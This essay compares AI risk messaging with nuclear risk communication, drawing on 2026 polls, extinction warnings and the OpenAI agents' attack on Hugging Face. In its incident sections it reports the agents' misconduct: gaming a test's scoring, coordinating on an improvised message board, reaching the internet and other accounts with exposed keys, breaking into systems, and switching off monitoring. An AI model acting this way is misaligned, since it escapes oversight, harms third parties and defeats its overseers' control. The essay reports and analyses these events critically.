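In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both built bombs and told the public that fallout was harmless. Some AI companies also judge the danger of their own product, but they call it enormous. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, AlgorithmWatch finds this suspicious and points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks. It suggests that talk of extinction drew politicians' attention away from documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.

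Companies could also have a financial motive. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), describing AI as dangerous helps companies raise money because it supports the idea that only a few of them can build it safely, but it also frightens consumers. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech*, however, argues that most executives at the largest technology companies dismiss extinction risk, and that the warnings come mainly from specialised AI developers. If such warnings reliably brought in money, more companies would presumably make them.

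A better test came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that the race to build AI that improves itself could end in humanity's destruction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Many people called this either a blunder or "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

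The warning "We have no plan" is unlikely to be marketing, because it is an odd thing to tell investors and it put Anthropic's listing at risk. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded that Anthropic postpone the listing until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

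A sincere warning can still be wrong. It also prompts what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the obvious response, which is to ask why the companies are racing to build AI if they believe their own warning. They could answer that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first, but every company can say that about every other, and the public has no way to check.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the break-in

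The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how a company behaves when a danger it has warned about occurs. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage the agents caused, but don't understand what the agents have been doing |
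| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI publicly identified itself within two days of detecting the activity, whereas TEPCO took two months to acknowledge its meltdowns. But OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026) did not mention the message board, the number of agents or the signs in May. It said "all evidence" suggested that the models were fixated on finding solutions to the test, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Either way, the agents were trying to cheat, so this correction matters less than the missing facts about how they had organised themselves.

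A week later OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. The same update disclosed that its models had used exposed passwords or keys to enter a few accounts on other services. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials had told the state of more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI's statement could still be accurate if the other cases were all less serious. The Japanese government's phrase "no immediate effect on health" was accurate, but like OpenAI's statement it left out what many people wanted to know.

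The statement's tone didn't help, because it invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models while reporting that those models had done something that might have been a crime if people had done it. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

Several people pressed OpenAI for a fuller account of the attack. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted far more detail so that others could learn from it. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman asked for a transcript. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that, besides transparency, the victim's chief executive wanted $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI's August report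 did include embarrassing facts, such as the unheeded signs in May, and it called the attack a "warning shot".

### An investigation on the company's terms

METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at around $400,000.

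OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could examine, which ended on 13 July, so the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own computers was outside the investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. This unusually frank admission shows the weakness of the arrangement, because investigators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to avoid offending them.

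A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and suggested a law requiring companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents. Japan's parliament appointed its own commission after Fukushima, and TEPCO had no say over what the commission published. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether training caused such behaviour and whether a company's remedies would work.

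California takes a harsher view of OpenAI's openness in its lawsuit. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. It calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of deceiving the public about its safeguards. OpenAI disputes these allegations. In Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has found, and that its response has been extensive and transparent.

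The suit cites some of OpenAI's publications, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. Other companies might conclude that publishing less is safer. A legal duty to report incidents would remove that choice.

No poll seems to have measured trust in OpenAI just before and after the attack. If the results of the experiments on nuclear managers apply to OpenAI, the company lost some trust by admitting the attack and would have lost much more by hiding it.

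### Does support for rules depend on fear of catastrophe?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. It measured perceived risk by averaging agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. People who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI development and 0.59 higher on support for banning advanced AI. For bans, this means that someone who scored 1.6 points higher on risk scored about one point higher on support, after allowing for demographics and trust.

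That is a strong relationship, but extinction is only one of the four statements, and people agreed with it least. Its average was 3.9, just below the midpoint, compared with 5.1 for harm to future generations. The survey also can't show that fear came first, since people who already wanted AI stopped may have been more willing to call it dangerous. Trust mattered separately, as people who trusted companies more were less keen on slowing AI, while those who trusted government more were keener.

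The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) gives more direct evidence that people can want rules without expecting disaster. Of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That share rose with pessimism, from 43% among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country to 57% among those who expected equal amounts of good and harm and 83% among those who expected a very negative effect. The 43% figure is rough because that group was only about 7% of the sample, or some 90 people.

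### How much the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national security testing of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation.

The voters preferred standards to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. The second result mostly shows that they dislike having no rules, though a campaigner could quote it as proof that Americans want AI stopped.

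Even the 78% may partly reflect the question's wording. The standards option specified protection against bioweapons and against AI escaping human control, while the other option put all responsibility for illegal use on users. The question therefore included a worst-case warning, and some voters might have been less enthusiastic about plain "safety standards".

Wording also moves opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on.

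| Poll (2026) | Proposal | Against | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | New data centres in the respondent's area | 49% | 21% |
| Washington AI Network | A data centre, before any mention of benefits | 47% | 34% |
| Washington AI Network | The same, with cheaper electricity, 500 local jobs, school funding and other benefits | 24% | 50% |
| AI Policy Institute | A local data centre with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
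| AI Policy Institute | A local data centre with rules on safety, security and jobs | 38% | 47% |

People whose minds are changed by a lower electricity bill were probably not objecting because of human extinction, since a lower bill does nothing to prevent it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. The Washington AI Network released its poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Microsoft and Nvidia, which profit from data centres, but the poll's initial figure for opposition is close to Annenberg's.

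Assuming that everyone who objects to a data centre fears AI would repeat the mistake of assuming that everyone who opposes a nuclear reactor fears small doses of radiation.

### From public demand to law

Popular demand has not produced much federal law. The Next Web (2026) said in June that the federal government had failed to produce a coherent framework for AI, despite months of deliberation and a scrapped executive order. After Coxon's warning in September, members of Congress promoted two bills. The FRONTIER Act would set up oversight of advanced models, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until safety rules existed. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", but senators who fear the risk may still vote against the bills.

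States have passed their own AI laws, and only 16% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute wanted to bar them from doing so. So people want governments to regulate AI, even though they don't expect them to do it well.

### Shunning work made with AI

Stigma made shoppers refuse food from Fukushima that had passed its tests. The closest parallel with AI is that people may reject a speech or a picture because a machine made it, whatever its quality. In the Washington AI Network's poll, 41% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who used AI to write speeches, advertisements or posts, and 17% said they would be more likely to. Among people who used AI several times a day, 43% said they would be more likely to.

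Those answers don't establish stigma. A voter may reasonably want to know what a candidate thinks, and a speech written by software is poor evidence of that. Others may expect AI to make mistakes. Gallup found that Americans rated AI worse than people at every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026. To isolate stigma from the quality of the writing, researchers would have to give two groups the same text, tell only one that AI wrote it, and check whether that group rated it lower.

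People's behaviour suggests little avoidance of AI. In the week before the poll, 28% of Americans had asked a chatbot about a symptom or a medicine, though only 16% trusted AI "a lot" to be accurate. Similarly, most patients who believe that radiation is harmful still accept X-rays. Chatbot users also don't face the stigma of being treated as contaminated, as survivors of Hiroshima and Goiânia did.

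### "Doomer" and "radiophobia"

"Doomer" is a common name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Some writers use it casually, as Lichtenberg (2026) did when discussing Coxon's resignation in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Others use it as a criticism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in a survey on extinction because many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat.

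Dietterich's objection to the survey's design is fair, and it would be just as strong without the word "doomer". Those who use the word can argue that it is accurate for some people, since Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The label fits others badly. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, so he thinks survival is at least four times as likely as extinction. Using the same word for Hinton and Yudkowsky obscures their disagreement over whether catastrophe is a serious possibility or the default outcome.

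A doctor can check a charge of radiophobia against an estimate of the radiation risk, but no measurement could show that a 10% estimate of the risk from AI is too high. Still, the label "radiophobia" did more harm than "doomer" to the people it described, because officials could use it to refuse them medical care and compensation. The people called doomers are often well-paid researchers with a large audience.

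Both words let a speaker discuss the person instead of the claim. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* emphasizes that Coxon spent at most five months at Anthropic, in a junior job. That is relevant to how much he knew about the company, though he had also spent about three years at OpenAI. It has no bearing on whether self-improving AI is dangerous. The other side's label is "denialism", which Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* applied to the muted reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although someone could accept every fact about the attack and still doubt that it makes extinction likely.

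### The case that worst-case framing will be costly

Suppose that pausing AI development for a year delays a medicine that would have saved 100,000 lives. There are about 8 billion people alive, so to save as many lives on average, the pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by:

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80,000

Nobody could show whether a pause had achieved this. The same reasoning would justify a second year and a third, because even an enormous loss is small compared with everyone's death. According to the NRC, American inspectors came to treat "as low as reasonably achievable" as "as low as possible", and AI rules could be interpreted just as strictly. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. If "demonstrate" came to mean proving that nothing could go wrong, no company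 could comply.

The losses would also be hard to see. A patient who dies before a drug exists doesn't know that a pause delayed it, just as nobody can link a particular death from air pollution to a closed German reactor. Sceptics of regulation add that AI widens access to legal and medical expertise, and that early rules could give China an advantage.

The reactor closures support this argument by showing that a rich democracy can give up a technology for fear of a catastrophe and cause real deaths that play little part in the debate, but the comparison is weaker in other ways. Closing a reactor takes away electricity that people already use, whereas a pause on more powerful AI would leave today's systems running. Researchers had measured how many people coal kills, while the medicine in the example is hypothetical. Germany's reactors also had decades of operating history that could be used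 to estimate the risk of an accident, and superintelligence has none. AI has not gone through anything like the German phaseout either, and companies are still spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop it.

### The case that reassurance is more dangerous

In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents escaping their restrictions, and the company was still running similar tests in July. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the earlier signs were. This could happen without anyone lying, because the people who had noticed the problem were not the ones who could stop the tests.

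*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that might be right, waiting for certainty is reckless, because nobody could correct a false reassurance after an extinction. A false alarm would do less harm. In the experiments on nuclear managers, those who openly raised a false alarm even gained some trust, and extinction warnings have so far not stopped Americans from asking chatbots medical questions.

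People from Pripyat and Namie were exposed to more radiation because officials stayed silent, and after Chernobyl many people did not believe officials even when they told the truth.

But Soviet officials had instruments showing a danger that was already present. No instrument measures the probability of extinction from AI, so a company that declines to predict extinction isn't withholding a measurement. It can still hide incidents. Disclosing escapes and near misses is a separate choice from warning about extinction, and a company could do either without the other. The history of nuclear accidents is a strong argument for publishing incidents and a much weaker one for presenting AI mainly through its worst possible outcome. California accuses OpenAI of having warned about AI cyberattacks for almost ten years while assuring the public that its safeguards were strong and running tests that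 it had reason to think those safeguards could not contain.
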